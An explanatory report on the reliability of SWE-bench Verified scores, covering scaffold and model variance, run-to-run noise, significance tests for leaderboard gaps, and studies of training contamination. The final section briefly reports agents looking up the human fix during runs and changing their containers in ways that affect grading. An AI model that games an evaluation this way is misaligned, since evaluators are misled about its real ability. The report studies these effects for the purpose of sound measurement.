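| 2. B is much weaker | 70%, 76% | 40%, 46% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| 3. B is much weaker and works badly in X | 70%, 76% | 20%, 46% | 82% | 13% | 5% |

In the first two cases, scaffold Y adds 6 points for both models, so the variance for the scaffolds is 9 (half the difference, squared). In the first case, the models' averages differ by only 2 points, so the variance for the models is 1 and the scaffold share is 9/10 of the total. In the second, the models' averages differ by 30 points, so the variance for the models is 225 and the scaffold share is only 9/234.

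The third case adds a poor pairing of model and scaffold, for example one where the model can't use the scaffold's tools properly. The scaffold's share rises from 4% to 13%, although nothing has changed for model A.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment resembles the first case, and Bulut's data resemble the second and third. Runs on the leaderboard solved between 0.4% and 79.2% of the tasks, so the model should account for much of the variance. The range of models also helps to explain why Bulut's two splits differ. Between the full leaderboard and the crossed runs, the estimated variance for scaffolds fell only from 1.19 to 0.85, but the variance for models tripled from 1.66 to 5.11. If the crossed runs had the same model variance as the full leaderboard, the shares would be about 59% for models, 30% for scaffolds and 11% for everything else.

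Some of the largest reported scaffold effects come from pairing a model with an unsuitable scaffold. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. These gaps show how much an unsuitable scaffold can lower a score, but they are weaker evidence about the difference between two good scaffolds.

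Dan and colleagues' results depend heavily on whether one model, Inkling, is included. With all three models, the average model variance is more than four times the average scaffold variance. This would count against Zhang and colleagues' thesis by their own test, but the thesis only covers comparable models, and Inkling is clearly weaker than the other two. Without Inkling, the two variances are nearly equal, at about 0.5 and 0.4 squared percentage points, and both are so small that chance could easily reverse their order. A fair test would need comparable models, several well-made scaffolds and tasks that the models still often fail.

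The first case in the table applies when choosing between two current models a few points apart. A difference of that size could come entirely from their scaffolds, unless both models ran in the same one. But scores have also risen over the long term within one scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, where the best results went from 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97.0% for Claude Opus 5. Mini-SWE-agent changed between versions and the reasoning settings varied, but changes in a scaffold this simple are unlikely to explain most of a 44-point gain.

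## How large must a score difference be to mean anything?

Two agents that score near 80% in one run each usually have to differ by about 17 tasks, or 3.4 percentage points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Many published gaps are smaller. Liu and colleagues compared neighbouring entries among the top thirty on the public leaderboard and could not rule out chance for the gap in any of the 29 pairs. Repeated runs can reveal smaller differences, but they can't remove the uncertainty from having only 500 tasks.

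### Two sources of chance

An agent's score varies from run to run and also depends on the choice of tasks. The 500 tasks represent a much larger set of similar issues, and a different 500 would have produced a somewhat different score, even for an agent that always gave the same answer to the same task.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from such a larger set. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole set. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, it is

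SE = √(p(1 − p) / N),

where p is the score and N is the number of tasks. At a score of 80%, this gives √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 3.5 points, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. At 96%, the standard error is 0.9 points and the interval is plus or minus 1.7.

For a single run, this formula covers both sources of chance. Miller separates them as follows:

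SE² = (task variance + run variance / K) / N,

where K is the number of times the agent attempts each task. The task variance reflects how much the agent's chance of success differs from one task to another. The run variance reflects how much its results vary on the same task. Extra runs reduce only the run variance.

The true uncertainty may be larger, because the formula assumes that the tasks are independent. An agent that is good at Django could do better on many of them at once. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. The correction is hard to estimate for SWE-bench Verified because its tasks come from only 12 projects.

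### Ten runs of the same agent

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the variation between runs directly. They tested three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) in two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym. They ran each combination at temperature zero and at a higher, recommended temperature, which made 12 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

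The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for instance, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with identical settings. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With the median standard deviation, two runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and publishing only the best of five runs would raise the reported score by about 1.7 points on average.

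*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points is not universal, and recommends measuring the spread for the agents being compared. Scores near 100% have less room to vary. If chance affects each task separately, the score of an agent that averages 96% can't have a standard deviation above 0.9 points. The gap between the scores of 96.0% and 97.0% that Anthropic and Vals AI reported for Claude Opus 5 could still easily be due to chance.

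Two later experiments found less variation than the median of 1.5 points. In *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five runs with the model MiniMax M2.5 scored between 79.6% and 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points. The system writes two patches for each task and selects one, which may remove some of the random variation. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, whose true value could be as high as 1 point.

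In *SWE-Proof* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 attempted all 500 tasks four times. It succeeded every time on 383 tasks, never on 47, and sometimes on the other 70. These figures imply that the overall score has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points between runs, although *SWE-Proof* uses a stricter pass criterion involving machine-checked proofs.

### Why do identical runs diverge?

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. If two runs differ in a single token, they may then issue different commands, read different output and try different fixes. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median point of divergence was the fifth token.

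At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so identical runs should produce identical text. But computers round numbers in their calculations, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the computer processes together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses. With the temperature set to zero, DeepSWE-preview's runs diverged at a median of token 56 instead of token 5, but the scores did not become more stable. For Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

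The task django-9296 requires a small addition to Paginator, a class that splits long lists into pages. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens. It then wrote that it would "search for" the class in one run and "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file and later inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

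Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero, while Devstral-2's stayed almost the same, at 63.5% and 63.8%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. An agent that used to solve a task half the time may then solve it every time or never. The variation between runs becomes variation between tasks, which repeated runs can't reduce.

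Memory limits and busy servers can also make identical runs differ.

### Solved once or solved every time?

Repeated runs make it possible to calculate two more measures. The probability that at least one of k attempts solves a task is called pass@k, and the probability that all k attempts solve it is called pass^k. If an agent solves a task in c out of m runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

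pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent solves a task in 4 of 10 runs, and k is 2. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten runs. In 15 of them both runs failed, and in 6 both succeeded. So pass@2 is 1 − 15/45, or 67%, and pass^2 is 6/45, or 13%.

Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym has a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the agent had the same 34.4% chance on every task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be below 1%. The agent must therefore solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never, while its results on the rest vary from run to run.

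Current models still show such a gap on harder benchmarks. *Robo-SWE* (2026) tests agents on 236 issues from robot software. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 60.2% of them at least once in three runs, but only 51.7% in all three.

Pass@5 is informative if a developer can tell which of five patches is correct, but pass^5 is closer to what matters if the agent works without review. Neither is comparable with a single-attempt score.

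Chance affects a user with only one task much more than a benchmark that averages over 500. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave six combinations of model and scaffold the same job of improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each combination 52 times. The typical variation between runs of one combination was larger than the difference between the best and worst combinations' averages. When they compared two combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

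### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Two agents that attempt the same 500 tasks face the same easy and hard ones, so some of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. A calculation that treats their scores as independent doesn't account for this. If both agents score 80%, it gives the difference a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, so they would have to be about 5 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant.

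A paired test compares the agents task by task and can detect smaller differences than an unpaired test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard of language models. The unpaired calculation typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one to detect the same difference.

The usual paired test for pass-or-fail results is the McNemar test. It ignores the tasks that both agents solve and those that both fail. Let b be the number of tasks that only agent A solves, and c the number that only agent B solves. If the agents are equally good, each of these disagreements is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c did. When there are many disagreements, one can use the approximation

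z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Suppose two agents disagree on 61 tasks, the median for neighbouring agents in Liu and colleagues' analysis. If A wins 31 and B wins 30, the one-task gap is no evidence that A is better. A split of 38 to 23, a gap of 15 tasks, has a p-value of about 0.07, and a split of 39 to 22, a gap of 17, has a p-value of about 0.04. The agents' scores must therefore differ by at least 3.4 points for the difference to be significant.

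The necessary gap depends on how often the agents disagree:

| Tasks on which the agents disagree | Smallest significant gap | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 tasks | 1.6 |
| 20 | 10 tasks | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12 tasks | 2.4 |
| 61 | 17 tasks | 3.4 |
| 100 | 22 tasks | 4.4 |

In a comparison of two single runs, a gap of fewer than six tasks can't be statistically significant. Even if one run solved five tasks that the other missed, and missed none that the other solved, the p-value would be 0.06. In Vals AI's ranking, Claude Opus 5 solved 485 tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro 482 and GPT-5.6 Sol 481, so first place isn't significantly ahead of second or third.

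Claude Fable 5, in seventh place, solved 475 tasks. Its ten-task gap to Opus 5 is significant only if their results differ on at most 20 tasks, which requires Fable 5 to have failed at least 10 of the 15 tasks that Opus 5 failed. The total scores don't show whether it did, so evaluators need to publish the result for every task. Such results are public for older agents; Stanford's AIMS lab, for example, has released them for 134 agents on all 500 tasks.

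If two agents disagree on about 61 tasks and their true scores differ by 17 tasks, the difference would go undetected in roughly half of all comparisons, because chance would push the measured gap below the threshold. Kotawala recommends aiming for an 80% chance of detection, which in this example would require a true difference of about 22 tasks, or 4.4 points.

### Can the leaderboard order its top entries?

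Liu and colleagues applied the McNemar test to the public leaderboard as it stood on 30 July 2026. Among the top thirty agents, the median gap between neighbours was one task. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly, and the lowest p-value was 0.545. Agents up to five places apart did not differ significantly either.

The top agents mostly solved the same tasks. All of the top ten had the same result on 336 of the 500 tasks. The two leaders each solved 396 tasks, and their results differed on only 36. Among agents that solved at least 370 tasks, the stronger agent in a pair typically solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. If their successes overlapped only by chance, that figure would be 77.4%.

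Removing the tasks on which the leaders agree would not help distinguish them, because the McNemar test already excludes those tasks. Liu and colleagues recalculated the scores using only the 209 tasks that some but not all of the top twenty solved. The spread of the top thirty grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no difference between neighbours in the ranking was significant. Adding more tasks of the same kind would be impractical, because the benchmark would need about 26,000 to separate a typical pair of neighbours near the top.

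Agents further apart in the ranking did differ. Of the 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly. But with 435 tests at the 5% level, about 22 would be significant by chance even if all the agents were equal. After a correction for this, 41 pairs remained significant.

Liu and colleagues used these tests to divide the top thirty into groups. Starting from the top, they added each agent to the current group unless it differed significantly from that group's leader, in which case it started a new group. This gave three groups:

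| Group | Agents | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 76.4–79.2% |
| 2 | 12 | 72.4–75.6% |
| 3 | 10 | 70.4–71.8% |

With the correction for multiple tests, there were only two groups, of 19 and 11 agents.

On the original SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks, the same test separated the agents in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. The agents' scores there ranged much more widely, from 0.2% to 52.6%, and neighbours typically differed by 42 tasks.

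A non-significant result does not show that two agents are equally good. If they disagree on 61 tasks and have a one-task gap, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.9 to +3.3 points, so either agent could be almost 3 points better. To show that they are practically equal, a researcher would have to choose a difference small enough to ignore and show that no part of the interval exceeds it in either direction. Liu and colleagues did not do this, and they describe their groups as descriptive only. The last agent in the first group solved 382 tasks and the first in the second group solved 378, which is not a significant difference.

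Each leaderboard entry is based on one run. Liu and colleagues say their tests therefore leave out variation between runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly argues that a paired test on two single runs describes those runs, not the methods behind them.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a reason to think this is too pessimistic. According to the paper, a single run's results already contain both kinds of noise, because chance acts separately on each task, so a paired test on single runs can account for both. The test can't account for something that affects a whole run, such as a slow server, or for a team that submits the best of several runs.

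The leaderboard also understates what later models can do. Its entries date from 2023 to 2025, and 27 entries in Vals AI's ranking score higher than its best one. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have solved at least 36 of the 51 tasks that all of Liu and colleagues' top ten failed. It also solved 42 more tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same scaffold, a difference that is statistically significant no matter how much their failures overlap. The benchmark could therefore still show large improvements between models, even though it could not reliably rank models with similar scores.

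### What does averaging over runs fix?

Averaging several runs makes a score less dependent on chance in any one run. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With their median σ of 1.5 points, each agent needs 9 runs to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 runs to detect a difference of 1 point. At Vals AI's cost of $1.29 per task, 36 runs of Opus 5 would cost about $23,000. For an agent with a σ of 0.7 points, 8 runs would be enough to detect a 1-point difference.

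These numbers account only for variation between runs. After 36 runs, an evaluator could show that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but that agent might not be better on another 500. Wang notes that variation between runs is all that matters if the evaluator cares only about a specific set of questions. Most people use a benchmark to judge a more general ability, so they also have to allow for the choice of tasks.

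Averaging several runs often makes a single agent's score only slightly more precise. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points for one run. The standard deviation between its runs was 1.1 points. Averaging an unlimited number of runs would remove that variation but leave a standard error of √(2.2² − 1.1²), or about 1.9 points.

Averaging can help much more in a paired comparison, where the shared difficulty of the tasks largely cancels out. Wang compared two versions of a model during training that had started from the same point. With one result per task on SWE-bench Verified, the difference had a z-score of 1.7, which is not statistically significant. When each version's results were averaged over five successive stages of training, the z-score rose to 3.5, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance.

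In that comparison, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the uncertainty from the runs. Two unrelated models may differ more in their strengths, so averaging over runs would probably help less. The McNemar test doesn't apply directly to averaged results. An evaluator can instead take the difference between the two agents' success rates on each task and calculate the standard error of the average difference.

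Averaging scores across runs does not correct errors that recur in every run. If a narrow test rejects an agent's usual fix, or the agent has memorised the answer, the average will be wrong by about as much as the score from a single run.

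## Have models seen the answers in training?

Models have almost certainly trained on the code behind SWE-bench Verified, and some can reproduce parts of the human fixes from memory. How much this contamination raises their scores is far less certain. Scores fell by 2 to 18 percentage points in three studies designed to remove this advantage, but something other than memory could explain part of the drop in each study.

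### What could a model have seen?

All twelve projects are public, so a model's training data may include a project's code, its release notes and discussions, the text of the issue, or the exact fix, which is the complete answer. A model trained on Django's code can find the right file quickly, as could a developer who has worked on Django for years. Release notes list new features by name, so they can reveal a name that the hidden tests require. The issue text adds little because the agent receives it anyway, but a model trained on it may connect it with the discussion that followed.

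Any copy of a repository made after the maintainers merged a fix contains the repaired lines, although the code may not link them to the issue. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) found all twelve of the benchmark's repositories and 78.9% of its fixes in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models that runs up to September 2023.

### OpenAI's memory probe

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models, for instance when GPT-5.2 solved the 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, django-14725, the hidden tests use a new parameter, edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning. It guessed that Django had introduced it "around 4.1 or 4.2" and reasoned that the code it was given might date from just before that.

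GPT-5.2 seems to have recalled the release notes here rather than the fix. It recalled that the parameter existed and roughly when it was added, which anyone who had used Django 4.1 could also know. But a model without this information would have had to guess the parameter's name.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to elicit information about the task from the other model. It could adapt the instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's answer based on earlier replies. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, on a scale from "none" to "strong".

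GPT-5 had the answer and could have revealed it in its questions, so a second judge checked each strong case for leaks. OpenAI also manually reviewed the examples it published.

The clearest example is django-11099, a task to fix a bug that lets Django accept usernames ending with a line break. Given only the task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and produced a patch with the right file, line numbers and search pattern.

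For django-11451, GPT-5.2 received the ID and part of the issue's title, which says that Django shouldn't query the database when there is no username. It wrote the same condition the maintainers had added, "if username is None or password is None". But it put the condition a few lines too early, before Django checks whether the username was passed under a custom field name, so logins that use such a field would fail.

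The Claude example is weaker evidence. Asked about astropy-13236, Claude Opus 4.5 named the correct file and method and quoted a comment and several lines of code. The fix deletes those lines, so they were in Astropy before it. GPT-5's question also included a description of the behaviour the fix was meant to stop. Claude had clearly memorised Astropy's old code, but this answer doesn't prove that the fix was in its training data.

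OpenAI concludes that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions. It does not report how many tasks produced strong evidence for each model, so the probe does not show how common this exposure was. It also finds that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but gives no figures.

### How often do models remember something?

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested whether models could name the faulty file from the issue alone. Song (2026) reports in *Cross-Context Verification* that the models were right up to 76% of the time on the benchmark and up to 53% of the time on repositories outside it.

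The 53% suggests that a model can often infer a file's name from the issue. The higher figure for the benchmark suggests that models are more familiar with its repositories, but some projects may just have more predictable file names. A model can also learn where Django's login code is without having seen a particular fix.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for more specific memories. Human experts divided each issue into short pieces, ordered from general to specific. The researchers showed the model the task's ID and a few pieces, then compared its answer with the hidden fix and tests. Depending on the answer, they revealed more of the issue or asked the model for more detail.

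They sorted correct details that the model had not been shown into three levels: the affected files or functions, the logic of the repair, and the lines of the patch or details of the tests. Every model tested showed clear evidence of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled patch or test details on more than 18% (over 90 tasks).

The 65% probably includes some good guesses, because a capable programmer can often tell from a detailed issue which file to change or how the fix should work. Patch and test details are harder to guess, unless the fix is very short. Running the same procedure on issues newer than the models would have shown how often a guess is mistaken for memorization, but Chen and colleagues report no such control.

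### Do models use these memories when they solve a task?

A model that can recite a fix when prompted may not do so when it is asked to solve the problem. Song therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt nine tasks five times each, in separate conversations and with the temperature at zero. The model saw the issue but not the repository. The idea is that a model with a memorised fix will write the same patch every time, while one that works out a solution will write somewhat different patches. Song combines three measurements into a contamination score:

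score = 0.5 × g + 0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.2 × (1 − s)

Here g is the patches' average similarity to the gold patch, d is how much the five patches differ from each other, and s is the standard deviation of their similarity to the gold patch. Five exact copies of the gold patch would score 1. A score of 0.6 or more counts as a sign of contamination.

Two tasks from OpenAI's examples scored highest, django-11451 at 1.0 and django-11099 at 0.956. For each task, Claude wrote five identical patches, taking about five seconds per patch and doing no analysis first. In separate runs where it had the repository, all its patches for these two tasks passed the tests.

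A third task, astropy-7606, scored 0.641. The five patches were almost identical but did not resemble the gold patch. Song suggests that Claude had memorised a different solution, perhaps from a community discussion. On the other six tasks, which scored between 0.37 and 0.53, Claude began by analysing the problem, and its patches varied.

One of the six was astropy-13236, so Song considers the earlier suspicion about this task a false positive for Opus 4.6. But besides using a different model version, OpenAI's probe asked Claude to quote code, while this test asked it to fix a bug.

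Identical patches don't always come from memory, because an easy problem may have only one obvious solution. The fix for django-11099 changes one symbol in each of two lines, and the issue, as Gemini recited it, already states the corrected pattern, so a model could copy it every time. Song cites a study by Aleithan and colleagues (2024) in which about a third of successful patches were for issues whose text or comments contained the solution.

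The experiment is also small, with nine tasks and one model. Song reports that the score perfectly separates contaminated from uncontaminated tasks (p ≈ 0.012), but the final grouping of the tasks depended on that same score. The result still needs to be tested on independently classified tasks.

### How many points does memory add?

Memory raises a score only on tasks that the agent would otherwise have failed. Suppose a model remembers a share r of the tasks. It solves a share a of these with the help of its memory, and would solve a share b without it. Memory then adds

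r × (a − b)

to the score. If a model remembers the fix for 18% of the tasks and always solves them, but would have solved 80% of them anyway, memory adds 3.6 percentage points. If it would have solved only 30% of them, memory adds 12.6 points.

Recall tests estimate r but can't measure b, because nobody can run the same model with its memory of the benchmark removed. Researchers have tried to work around this by using newer issues, selecting tasks whose fixes a model probably hasn't seen, and disguising the repositories.

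### Comparing old issues with new ones

In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) built an automated system that collects new GitHub issues. They ran seven open models five times each on both SWE-bench Verified and issues from March and April 2025, using the same simple scaffold and prompts.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | March–April 2025 issues | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
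| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 1.7 |

Every model did worse on the new issues. Contamination would explain this, but the new tasks may also be harder or less fair. The new tasks come from a much wider range of repositories, and a language model checked their quality instead of human reviewers. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, and say only that the older scores "might be inflated".

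Task quality could explain a difference of this size. GPT-4o's score doubled when OpenAI's reviewers removed the unfair tasks from the original SWE-bench, even though the model's training data had not changed.

Comparing the two versions of DeepSeek-V3 depends less on difficulty. The newer version gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but lost 0.6 on the March–April issues, as one might expect if it had learned more about the benchmark without getting better at programming. But it gained 2.6 points on a separate set of issues from January 2025. The scores on new issues have standard errors of roughly 0.6 to 1.6 points, so these results don't settle whether the newer version had learned more about the benchmark.

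### Comparing tasks within the benchmark

Wu and colleagues tried to identify the tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose fixes a model had not seen. They first test whether the model was trained on the repository at all, by giving it the beginning of a code snippet and checking whether it can supply a particular word that follows. They choose snippets that recur in the repository but whose missing word is rare elsewhere and hard to infer from the context.

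Suppose a model that had never seen the repository would get each word right with probability P₀. The probability that it would get at least k out of n words right is then

p = Σ C(n, i) × P₀ⁱ × (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

A value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the model trained on the repository. All the closed models in the study met this threshold for all twelve projects.

In the second step, which doesn't involve the model, Wu and colleagues check whether the fix was still in the repository just before the model's training cutoff. They compare the code or, if that is inconclusive, run the tests. If the fix was still there, they count the task as contaminated. They tried the complete method on StarCoder2, an open model with known training data. It caught 98% of the contaminated tasks and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones.

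This left 174 clean tasks for agents using Claude 4 models and 149 for those using GPT-5. The top ten agents' resolve rates were 5.2% to 11.8% lower in relative terms on the clean tasks than on the full benchmark, a drop of about 4 to 8 percentage points.

The clean tasks are not a representative sample, though. Developers later removed or rewrote the fixes for most of them, and they tend to be harder, with 15% of the 174 rated as taking over an hour, compared with 9% of the full benchmark. Weighting the clean tasks to match the benchmark's mix of difficulty shrinks the drop for the leading agent, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, from 4.1 points to 1.2. The largest drop, for OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, shrinks from 8.3 points to 5.3. Code that developers keep rewriting may also be difficult in ways that these ratings don't measure.

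Wu and colleagues emphasise that scores fell by at least 20% on the tasks rated at one to four hours, and suggest that models rely more on memory when a bug is hard. But only 42 tasks have that rating, and at most 25 of them are clean. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 solved 14 of the 42 and 6 of the 25, so two more solved tasks would have almost closed the gap.

They also found that the overall drop was smaller for newer models, at 42.5% for the best agent using GPT-4, from 2023, and 5.2% for the one using Doubao-Seed, from 2025. They take this as a sign that newer models generalise better. The larger share of hard tasks in the clean set probably also lowers weak models' scores more in relative terms, because they solve few hard tasks.

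The method shows only whether a model probably had the chance to see a fix, not whether it remembers the fix. It also doesn't cover issue texts or discussions, so models may have seen those for some "clean" tasks.

### Disguising the repositories

Chen and colleagues kept the tasks but changed how the repositories looked. They reworded the issues, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered the definitions within files, and rewrote the code around each bug without changing its behaviour. For example, Django's class QuerySet might appear everywhere as LedgerSuite. A program translated the agent's commands back to the real names. They ran the tests on the reordered and rewritten code and confirmed that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

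They ran four models in mini-SWE-agent and averaged the results over three different disguises of each repository:

| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The largest drop, for Gemini, comes from the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall, so it probably overstates the effect on the full benchmark.

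For the other three models, Chen and colleagues also tested each change separately. Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue lowered DeepSeek's score by 2 points and didn't change the other two models' scores, so the exact wording seems to matter little.

The agents also took more steps in the disguised repositories. For the two models whose actions the researchers broke down, more than 80% of the additional steps went into exploring the repository rather than editing or testing. In django-11999, where Django overwrites a user-defined method, the agent submitted the same patch in both versions but took 37 steps in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one.

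This suggests that much of the advantage comes from knowing the repository rather than remembering the fix. Whether that counts as inflation depends on what the score is used for, because a model's knowledge of Django helps a developer who works on Django but not a company with private code.

The new names may also make the code harder for anyone to understand, since "Ledger" describes a database query less clearly than "Query" does. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories for 110 issues created after GPT-5.4-mini was released. The model solved 17.27% of the issues both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder in general.

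But 17.27% is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by about a quarter. A similar loss here would be four or five tasks, which is small enough to be hidden by chance. The newer issues probably also come from repositories the model knew less well, so the disguise had less knowledge to remove. New issues from the same twelve projects would make a better control, because the model would know the code but could not have seen the fixes.

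### Do models do better on older tasks?

Older fixes have had more time to spread through forums, tutorials and copies of the code, so a model that relies on memory might do better on them. Liu and colleagues compared the year of each pull request with the share of the top ten agents that solved the task. The correlation was −0.069 (95% interval −0.148 to +0.012). The top agents may have done very slightly better on older tasks, but the difference could easily be chance.

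This doesn't rule out contamination. SWE-bench has been public since late 2023, so all of its fixes were available before the leading 2025 models finished training. If a model has seen every fix, the age of a task may make little difference.

Liu and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that the agents mostly solve the easier tasks. This is hard to distinguish from memorisation because easy tasks often have short fixes, which are also easier to memorise. A high score on them could therefore come from skill, memory or both.

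### How does Anthropic screen for memorised fixes?

Anthropic filters benchmark material out of its training data but accepts that some will get through. *Benchmark Contamination*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company checks SWE-bench results. A Claude model compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the fix was memorised. The estimate rises when code or distinctive comments match word for word, but not for similarities that any competent programmer would produce.

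Some overlap between a model's patch and the reference solution is normal. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) compared models' successful patches with the reference solutions for a different set of tasks, which involve reorganising code. Of the distinct lines added by either the model or the reference solution, an average of 51% appeared in both for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35% for GPT-5.4. The researchers found no clear evidence of memorisation, which would have produced many near-perfect matches.

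Anthropic can remove the tasks whose memorisation estimate is above a chosen threshold and recalculate the scores. According to *Section 6*, a summary of the system card's chapter on capabilities, Mythos Preview's improvement on SWE-bench held up at every threshold. Copied fixes therefore don't seem to explain its 13-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, though they could still inflate both models' scores by a similar amount.

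Anthropic has continued to use such screens. Raghavendra and colleagues report that its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe checking SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks for memorised tasks and excluding the flagged tasks. When Anthropic could not resolve contamination in MMMU-Pro, a test with images and text, it left that benchmark out of the Mythos Preview system card.

Comparing patches can miss cases where a model remembers a useful detail but doesn't copy the fix. In django-14725, GPT-5.2 needed to remember only the name of one parameter and could have written the rest of the patch itself. Such details help most on tasks with narrow tests, and Anthropic's recent models must have passed many of these tasks to exceed the 83.6% ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit. Separate results for those tasks would therefore show more about memory than the filtered overall score does.

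## Can an agent find the answer or affect the grading during a run?

An agent can find the human fix during a run if the issue text contains it, if the repository's history includes later commits, or if the agent can use the internet. On SWE-bench Pro, blocking access to later commits and the internet lowered two models' scores by 14 and 21 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a review of 2025 models found that they looked up the fix in very few runs, but some newer models do so far more often. Agents have also changed their containers in ways that affect grading. Evaluators can largely prevent this effect by testing the patch in a fresh container.

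Unlike contamination in training, run-time leakage doesn't require the model to have seen the fix before, so it can affect even a benchmark whose issues are newer than the model.

### Solutions in the issue text

A user who reports a bug sometimes also explains how to fix it. Aleithan and colleagues (2024) studied one early agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, on the original SWE-bench and found that 32.67% of its successful patches had such help and 31.08% passed because of weak tests. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, leaving out these cases lowered the agent's resolve rate from 12.47% to 3.97%.

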